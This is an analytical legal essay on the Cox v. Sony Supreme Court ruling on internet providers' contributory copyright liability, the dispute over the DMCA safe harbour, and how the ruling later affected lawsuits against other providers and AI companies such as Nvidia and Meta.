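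The labels' lawyer warned that a win for Cox would make the safe harbour "a dead letter", according to Complete Music Update's *Copyright safe harbour will be trashed if Cox wins Supreme Court appeal* (2025). *Supreme Court Hears Cox v. Sony in a Battle Over ISP Responsibility*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, explains the reasoning that a termination policy would be an odd condition for the safe harbour if providers were liable only for promoting infringement.

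Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defences and does not expressly make providers liable for serving known infringers. He relied on section 512(l), under which a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbour "shall not bear adversely" on its argument that it did not infringe.

Section 512(l) fully rebuts the claim that Cox was liable because it had lost the safe harbour. The labels, however, argued that the safe harbour shows what Congress believed about liability in 1998. Section 512(l) does little to rebut that argument, because it governs how courts treat a provider that fails to qualify.

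Thomas's point about defences is stronger. Congress can protect companies from a liability they fear without deciding that the liability exists. Sotomayor herself wrote that Congress passed the DMCA without knowing the "outer bounds" of secondary liability. If so, Congress took the risk that courts would later set those bounds narrowly and companies would have less need for the safe harbour.

### Sotomayor's charge that the safe harbour is obsolete

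Sotomayor thought Thomas had gone too far for this explanation to work. Courts normally try to give effect to every part of a statute, and she accused the majority of consigning the safe harbour "to obsolescence". Congress had struck a balance in which providers took reasonable steps against piracy but did not have to respond to every infringement. Under the new rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection "to every single infringer who wants one", and Cox was free to abandon its anti-piracy procedure.

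In a footnote, Sotomayor answered the possible reply that providers still need the safe harbour because they can be liable for inducing infringement or selling a service tailored to it. To qualify, a provider has to reasonably implement its policy against repeat infringers. She did not think Congress intended the defence for a company that designs its service for piracy or promotes it as friendly to infringement.

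The footnote is right about companies that really do these things, since they could hardly claim to enforce a serious policy at the same time. But the safe harbour can also help a provider that faces a weak accusation. If a copyright owner argued that advertisements about fast music downloads encouraged piracy, for example, a provider with a good termination policy could use the defence to avoid damages without having to win that argument.

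The footnote also leaves out vicarious liability, and other appeals courts could still be stricter with providers on that than the Fourth Circuit was. The safe harbour also protects qualifying providers from damages for direct infringement, which the industry worried about in the 1990s.

Sotomayor's best support came from Cox's own lawyer, Rosenkranz, who agreed at oral argument that the safe harbour would not "do anything at all" under Cox's proposed rule. Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* presents this as a concession that the DMCA itself would become meaningless. That reading is too broad, because the DMCA has other parts and Rosenkranz represented a company that only provides internet access. A lawyer's answer cannot settle the meaning of a statute, but this one is good evidence that the ruling removed most of the safe harbour's practical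 value for companies like Cox.

### Would Sotomayor's own rule have saved it?

Sotomayor's approach would not have given the safe harbour much more effect than the majority's rule. An infringement notice never identifies the person who used the connection. If liability requires that knowledge, a provider can ignore most notices about homes, and nearly all notices about universities and regional providers, without aiding and abetting anyone. The exceptions would be customers who confess or whom the provider identifies in some other way. A cautious provider might then prefer to learn as little as possible about its customers, although a court could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

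The International Center for Law & Economics' *Decorative Safe Harbors* argues that *Twitter* and the Cox ruling both help make statutory safe harbours "decorative" by narrowing the underlying liability. Sotomayor's alternative rule, which she based on *Twitter*, would have kept some risk of liability for internet providers, and therefore some reason to qualify for the safe harbour. But it would not have restored the strong incentive providers had when they could lose a lawsuit for ignoring notices.

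### Companies that store users' files

The safe harbour matters more for companies that host material, such as video sites, which must act on takedown notices to qualify for it. Mass Law Blog argues that a host can now ignore such notices without contributory liability, as long as it does not actively promote infringement. This follows from Thomas's rule, which covers any "provider of a service". The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, reads the decision as applying only to internet providers that do not host or copy infringing material, but Thomas did not state that limit.

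Ochoa nevertheless expects hosts to keep removing files. A host may face claims for direct or vicarious infringement, neither of which requires proof that the host intended anyone to infringe, and the safe harbour can protect it from both. Sotomayor's claim that the safe harbour is obsolete is therefore persuasive for access providers, but not for the rest of section 512.

### The Register of Copyrights and the broadband industry

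Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office and advises Congress on copyright law, criticized the ruling at a Stanford Law School event on 3 April 2026. She called it "shocking" that the Court had thrown out decades of law with so little analysis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court’s ‘Shocking’ Cox Opinion* (2026). She also said the justices had not fully grappled with Congress's intention to continue secondary liability.

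Perlmutter was milder at a Senate hearing on 12 May. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether the decision had changed the balance struck in the DMCA, Perlmutter replied that it had left "a bit of a hole in the law" (Donaldson, 2026, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*). She suggested that Congress could write contributory liability into the statute or directly address infringement through online services. She also thought the ruling had altered providers' incentives to curb infringement, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*.

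She also proposed "no-fault" injunctions, court orders that do not depend on proving the provider liable. Her written statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), recommended using them to make internet providers block foreign websites devoted mainly to piracy. Such orders could make pirated music harder to find, but they would not replace the incentive to act against repeat infringers, because customers who already have the files could still share them directly. A new rule on contributory liability was not among the statement's five priorities for legislation.

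Josh Bercu, writing for the broadband industry's side on 10 June, disagreed with her. In *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026), he argued that the ruling "did not gut copyright law", endorse piracy or tell internet providers to ignore infringement, and that it left the DMCA's cooperative framework in place.

Bercu is right about what the Court ordered. Copyright owners can still sue the people who infringe, and the safe harbour remains in the statute. Thomas also treated Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had not induced infringement, which gives providers some reason to keep sending warnings.

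Perlmutter has the better argument about incentives. An access provider that does not promote piracy can now largely choose whether to cooperate, because doing nothing about a repeat infringer is not enough to make it contributorily liable. When Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested at oral argument that Cox would face no future liability risk if it won, Rosenkranz answered, "That is correct."

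## What happened to the case and to similar lawsuits afterwards?

In its formal judgment, the Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit and sent the labels' case against Cox back to that court for further proceedings. It also ordered the labels to pay Cox $11,599.75 in costs, nearly all of it for printing.

The Fourth Circuit still had to decide another appeal by Cox. Cox had asked the trial court in Virginia for relief from the judgment under Rule 60, which lets a court reopen a finished case for reasons such as new evidence or misconduct. The dispute was about a hard drive of MarkMonitor's data that the labels had used to prove their case. TorrentFreak's *Cox Appeals Billion Dollar Piracy Verdict Over 'Concealed Evidence'* reported that Cox accused the labels of concealing evidence. It also reported that a court had ordered MarkMonitor's representative to appear without coaching from the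 plaintiffs' lawyers, and that the plaintiffs had settled the day before. The trial court refused to reopen the case. Answering Cox's appeal, the labels said that Cox "clearly regret some of its trial team's decisions" and was trying to use hindsight to get a second trial, according to Complete Music Update (2024).

According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a summary dated 1 June 2026, the Fourth Circuit reversed the trial court's refusal and told it to enter judgment for Cox. In that appeal, Cox had asked only for a new trial or at least the chance to gather more evidence. The summary attributes the outcome to the Supreme Court's ruling, so the reversal does not show that Cox was right about the hard drive.

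It is unclear whether the Virginia court has entered the judgment, but this should be a formality because a trial court has to follow an appeals court's instructions. It is also unclear whether Cox will recover any of its legal fees.

### How the two sides reacted

Mitch Glazier, head of the RIAA, said the trade body was disappointed that the Supreme Court had overturned a jury's finding that Cox contributed to "mass scale copyright infringement". Orrick, Cox's law firm, called the ruling a "resounding win" in *Cox Communications Secures Historic Supreme Court Victory in Internet Copyright Case* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, expected the ruling to rein in "dubious" liability claims and give online businesses more certainty (CCIA, 2026).

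According to Complete Music Update (2026), the major record companies insisted at first that the ruling was "narrow", which would leave them more room to sue other companies. By July, in a letter to another appeals court, they were quoting the Register of Copyrights, who had called it "cataclysmic". That description helped to explain why they no longer wanted to pursue a case they had been winning.

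### The lawsuits against Verizon, Altice and Frontier

The labels had sued several other internet providers on the same theory. Most of those cases ended quickly:

| Provider | Amount at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Settled in May 2025 |
| Verizon | Over $2.6 billion | Dropped in April 2026 |
| Altice USA | Over $1.6 billion | Dropped in April 2026 |
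| Grande | $46.8 million jury award, cancelled in 2024 | Labels have given up on the merits, but the parties are fighting over costs |
| RCN | No total reported | RCN has asked the court to dismiss the case |

Verizon faced the largest claim. The labels sued it in July 2024 over 17,335 works, which would have come to $2.6 billion at the statutory maximum of $150,000 each. They said they had sent Verizon more than 340,000 infringement notices since early 2020. More than 500 subscribers had drawn at least 100 notices each, and one had drawn 4,450, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record labels' $2B+ copyright lawsuit against Verizon jointly dismissed*.

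In some ways, the allegations against Verizon were worse than the evidence against Cox, which listed only 49 accounts with more than 100 notices. But under the Supreme Court's rule, no number of notices would have been enough to make Verizon liable. The labels and Verizon agreed to end the case on 22 April 2026, four weeks after the ruling.

The labels dropped their December 2023 lawsuit against Altice in the same week. Both cases had been on hold until the Supreme Court ruled. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* explains that the dismissals are "with prejudice", so the labels cannot bring the same claims again, and that each side pays its own costs. In the Verizon case, the labels gave up claims of both contributory and vicarious infringement.

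The music companies BMG and Concord had separately sued Altice, whose internet brand is Optimum. That case had already ended permanently in 2024, after 18 months, according to TorrentFreak's *Billion Dollar Music Piracy Lawsuit Against Optimum is Over, Permanently*.

Frontier settled on undisclosed terms about a month before the Supreme Court agreed to hear Cox's appeal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Labels settle copyright suit with Frontier Communications after years-long battle*. If Frontier paid anything, waiting might have saved it money, because a year later the labels would have had little hope of winning the contributory claim.

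The film companies behind *The Hitman's Wife's Bodyguard* and other movies also dropped a lawsuit against RCN in April 2026, and a similar case against the provider WideOpenWest ended a month later.

### Grande and the $4 million bond

The labels had come closest to another large award in their case against Grande, the Texas provider. They sued in 2017, and in 2022 an Austin jury found Grande liable for willful contributory infringement of 1,403 recordings. The jury awarded $46.8 million, or about $33,400 per recording, a third of the rate in the Cox case.

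In October 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld the finding of liability against Grande but cancelled the $46.8 million award, because the trial court had wrongly allowed separate damages for each song (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Undoes $47 Million Music Piracy Award Against ISP* (2024)). On 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to apply the new rule (Bloomberg Law's *High Court Sends Grande Case Back to Fifth Circuit After Cox* (2026)). Grande thereby escaped the finding of liability and a new trial on damages. The Fifth Circuit had already cancelled the award, although some news reports say the justices threw it out that day.

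The labels told the Fifth Circuit on 29 July that they did not intend to pursue the merits further. They had offered to drop the case for good if each side paid its own costs, but Grande refused. It wants a judgment in its favour and repayment of its costs, including about $4 million it says it spent on an appeal bond, which guarantees that the winner at trial will be paid if the appeal fails.

Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away* describes the two sides' letters setting out their positions. Grande argued that the labels could not win under the new standard because they had never tried to prove inducement. They had always said that providing internet service to known infringers was enough.

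The labels asked the Fifth Circuit to cancel the judgment and send the case back to the trial court, an outcome that would leave each side to pay its own appeal costs. They said Grande had never substantiated the $4 million. They also said it could have asked to be released from the bond in October 2024, when the award was cancelled, but waited until August 2025. The delay is a reasonable objection to the later premiums but a weaker one to the earlier premiums, because Grande needed the bond while it appealed against a judgment that was later overturned.

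### RCN's "last" lawsuit

RCN is a sister company of Grande, and both now use the Astound Broadband brand. The labels sued RCN in New Jersey in 2019, and the court let the claims go ahead in 2020. Around September 2026, RCN asked the court to reconsider that decision and dismiss the case, calling it "virtually identical" to the one against Cox.

RCN also argued that the labels and other copyright owners had dropped every other secondary infringement case against an internet provider. Van der Sar points out in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that the Grande case was not formally over. But RCN's was the major labels' only suit in which the merits were still in dispute.

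The labels' case against RCN had made little progress in four years. In May 2022, a magistrate judge put witness interviews on hold until the parties finished exchanging documents, and they had since filed at least 20 letters about that exchange. They argued largely over whether RCN could keep internal records about the DMCA confidential. RCN claimed that the labels had sued it to gain leverage in settlement talks with Grande, and that they were continuing the case because RCN might pay to avoid a ruling on those records. The labels had not yet responded when Van der Sar wrote about the motion.

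The contributory claim looks very weak unless the labels can show that RCN encouraged piracy. The vicarious claim is less certain. RCN relies on the Fourth Circuit's reasoning about flat monthly fees, but a New Jersey court follows the Third Circuit and does not have to accept that reasoning. The labels would still have trouble if, as with Cox, they cannot show that piracy brought in customers.

### A judgment based on vicarious liability

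Vicarious liability can still matter after the ruling, as a case against a web host shows. In November 2025, the satellite television company DISH won $41.85 million from Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian company that had advertised its hosting as "DMCA Ignored". DISH said pirate television services used the company's servers and that Virtual Systems had ignored more than 500 takedown notices. DISH won by default because Virtual Systems did not respond to the lawsuit before the judgment.

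Virtual Systems later hired lawyers in Seattle, who argued that the Cox ruling undermined the judgment. Judge Barbara Rothstein rejected the argument in November 2026, as reported in Van der Sar's *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*. She explained that a later change in the law does not normally reopen a final judgment. In any case, the Supreme Court "did not review or alter vicarious liability", which alone was enough to support the judgment.

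She was right about what the Supreme Court decided, but a default judgment is weak evidence of how a contested claim of vicarious liability would turn out. DISH might also have won under the new rule for contributory liability, because a host that tells customers it ignores copyright complaints comes much closer to encouraging infringement than Cox did. Virtual Systems admits that some of its marketing used the phrase "DMCA-Ignored" for servers in Ukraine, but denies having a policy of ignoring complaints.

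### Have companies stopped acting on notices?

There is little public evidence on whether internet providers now warn or disconnect fewer customers, but some figures are available from the discussion site Reddit. It banned 118 forums for repeat infringement in the first half of 2026, 79% fewer than in the previous six months, according to Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. Bans of individual users also fell sharply.

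There isn't good evidence that the Cox ruling caused this drop. Reddit gave no explanation, and nearly half of the period came before the ruling. Over the same six months, Reddit removed 19% more material in response to copyright notices, which doesn't suggest that it had stopped taking them seriously. As a host, Reddit also has more reason than an access provider to keep its safe harbour.

### Site-blocking bills in Congress

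The main proposals in Congress would make internet providers block foreign pirate websites. PYMNTS's *Congress Eyes Unified Pirate Site-Blocking Bill After Supreme Court Copyright Decision* (2026) reported in April that the ruling had given this idea new urgency. A draft of one of the bills had already circulated in 2025.

Members of Congress introduced two competing bills within ten days of each other in September 2026. Representative Darrell Issa sponsored the American Copyright Protection Act (ACPA). Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ben Cline introduced the DEFEND IP Act, which has support from both parties and a group of senators behind it. Van der Sar, in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*, compares them:

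| | ACPA | DEFEND IP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest internet provider covered | 100,000 monthly users or subscribers | 50,000 subscribers |
| Virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt and reroute traffic | Covered | Excluded if the company offers only a VPN |
| Sites with lawful uses | Can be blocked if those uses have only limited commercial significance | Can be blocked only if no other use is commercially significant |
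| Protection from damages for internet providers | Yes | No |
| Compensation for wrongful blocking | Up to $250,000, if the copyright owner made the error | None |

Both bills would let copyright owners ask a federal court for a blocking order and let providers choose the technical method. Neither deals directly with the conduct that led to the Cox lawsuit. Issa's bill would also give providers extra protection from damages.

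The Register of Copyrights' idea of writing contributory liability into the statute would address the ruling more directly.

### Technology companies and AI training

Companies that don't provide internet access soon cited the ruling too. Within days, X Corp. cited it in asking a court in Nashville to dismiss a lawsuit by music publishers. The Congressional Research Service expects copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold online platforms, including AI companies, liable for what their users do.

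The Supreme Court's Cox ruling concerns liability for copying by someone else, so it matters in AI cases only when the plaintiffs claim that the AI company is responsible for other people's infringement. The Court did not address whether an AI company itself infringes copyright by training a model on copyrighted works, or whether fair use permits that training.

The Cox ruling does not change the fair use ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by authors against Meta. In 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's use of 13 authors' books to train its Llama models was fair use. He called the use "highly transformative" and found that the authors had not presented enough evidence of harm, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*. He also stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general. In July 2026, Chhabria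 made the authors wait to appeal so that a higher court could consider the issue together with other cases (Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*).

### Nvidia's download scripts

The most extensive dispute over the ruling in an AI case involves Nvidia, which makes chips and software for AI. The novelists Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan accuse the company of direct copyright infringement for training a language model on The Pile, a large collection of text that included nearly 197,000 books.

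The plaintiffs also accuse Nvidia of helping its customers infringe. Companies use Nvidia's NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit, to build their own language models. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), the plaintiffs say the toolkit came with scripts, or small programs, that let customers download The Pile and prepare it for training.

Nvidia wrote to the court about the Cox ruling within days, and Judge Jon Tigar asked for further arguments on it. In its brief of 3 April, NVIDIA (2026) compared itself to Cox, saying it "simply provided a software framework for building AI models". It denied encouraging infringement, arguing that the authors had not identified any advertisement or instruction telling customers to infringe. The download option was off by default, and customers could change the script to use any data.

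Nvidia also argued that the framework was not tailored to infringement, since customers could train models on licensed or public-domain text, or use it for speech recognition and biomolecular analysis. It warned that if one possible misuse were enough for liability, the makers of cloud platforms and other general software would be at risk too. It added that neither knowing what its tools could do nor failing to disable the option was enough to make it liable.

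Judge Tigar let the authors' contributory infringement claim against Nvidia go ahead on 5 May. The law blog post *Judge Tigar dismisses vicarious liability claim but allows all others* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that he found the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged both inducement and a technology specially adapted for infringement. Nvidia had described the whole framework, but the case depended on the scripts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit* reports the plaintiffs' claim that the scripts have no purpose except to make infringement faster.

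The disagreement is about what counts as the "service". The framework clearly has substantial lawful uses, but a script that only fetches a collection of pirated books may have none. Justice Thomas did not explain whether a court can judge one feature separately from the rest of a product. If courts must judge the product as a whole, a company could protect a piracy tool by including it in a larger lawful product, but if they can judge features separately, a company might be liable for a minor feature that few customers use.

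Nvidia's brief does not fully avoid this problem. Nvidia first argued that inducement depended on how a company promoted its product, not on what it had designed the product to do. But it later wrote that the relevant question was whether a service "is designed for infringement". The authors can say that they allege exactly this about the scripts.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that Tigar was deciding only whether the authors had described a valid claim, not whether they had proved it. If the scripts work equally well with lawful data, as Nvidia says, the argument about tailoring becomes much weaker. Nvidia also says that the authors have not identified any customer who used the scripts to download The Pile. This could be a serious gap at trial, since contributory infringement requires that somebody else infringed.

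In a group of authors' copyright lawsuit against Nvidia, Judge Tigar dismissed the vicarious infringement claim but left the plaintiffs free to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). Nvidia had told him that the Cox ruling did not affect that claim.

### Meta's use of BitTorrent

The lawsuits against Meta are less like Cox's because the plaintiffs accuse Meta itself of using BitTorrent. In *Kadrey*, the authors say that Meta downloaded their books from pirate libraries while uploading them to other BitTorrent users. They had already claimed that this was unlawful distribution, and they wanted to add a contributory infringement claim based on the same facts.

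Judge Chhabria allowed the new infringement claim in the authors' AI case on 25 March 2026, the day of the Supreme Court's ruling. Whitford (2026) reports in *US judge 'reluctantly' allows new infringement claim in authors' AI case* that he did so "reluctantly", to protect the other authors the case might cover. He thought the authors' lawyers should have included the claim earlier, according to Daily Journal's *Judge allows Meta to amend copyright claim*.

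On the same day, in a lawsuit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media that was also before Chhabria, Meta told him about the Cox ruling. He later refused to dismiss that company's contributory claim as well. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that his opinion did not mention the Cox ruling. The omission is surprising because the ruling had just changed the test for such claims and Meta had offered to submit a brief about it.

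MLex, a legal news service, suggested that the ruling might help Meta less than it helped Cox because the BitTorrent users in Cox's case were its customers, while the authors are complaining about Meta's own conduct. That is a good reason to expect the direct claims to survive, but it supports the contributory claims less, because they still require proof that Meta intended other people to infringe. Meta may have uploaded pieces of books only to get the faster downloads that BitTorrent gives to users who upload.

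### The adult film lawsuit

Meta also raised the Cox ruling in a lawsuit by Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media, which own adult films. The companies allege direct, contributory and vicarious infringement, and say Meta collected their films to train AI models. Their investigators linked 47 of Meta's corporate IP addresses to 157 downloads between 2018 and 2025. The investigators also found other addresses that seemed to be coordinated with these, and put the total at 6,008 downloads of at least 2,396 films.

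Meta argued that employees, contractors or visitors could have downloaded the films for personal use. It cited *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales*, the care home case that Cox had also used in its defence.

On 11 June 2026, Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss any of the film companies' claims against Meta. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), she found enough to suggest a coordinated effort to gather data. Several IP addresses had downloaded files with similar names on the same day, ranging from pornography to cartoons and sitcoms, as if a program were searching for keywords. She also held that the companies did not need to show that Meta had used their films to train a particular model, because they were suing over the downloading and uploading, which would be infringement whatever Meta did with the files.

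If it turns out that individuals downloaded the films for themselves, as Meta says, the secondary claims would become more important and Meta's position would be closer to Cox's.

The lawsuit has since grown to cover 2,973 films and could be worth up to $446 million, according to Van der Sar's *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific 'John Doe' Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive*. Strike 3 now wants to connect it to a separate case about nearly 20,000 files downloaded at the home of a Meta executive. Strike 3 says the executive downloaded them for work, while Meta denies that the downloads had any link to the company.

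### Microsoft and the word "tailored"

Copyright owners have started to adapt their complaints to the new rule. In the combined copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, news publishers asked for permission to allege that Microsoft "tailored" its systems to contribute to infringement by OpenAI. Microsoft opposes the change. Thomas's definition of "tailored" will be an obstacle for the publishers, because Microsoft will probably argue that its computing systems have many lawful uses.
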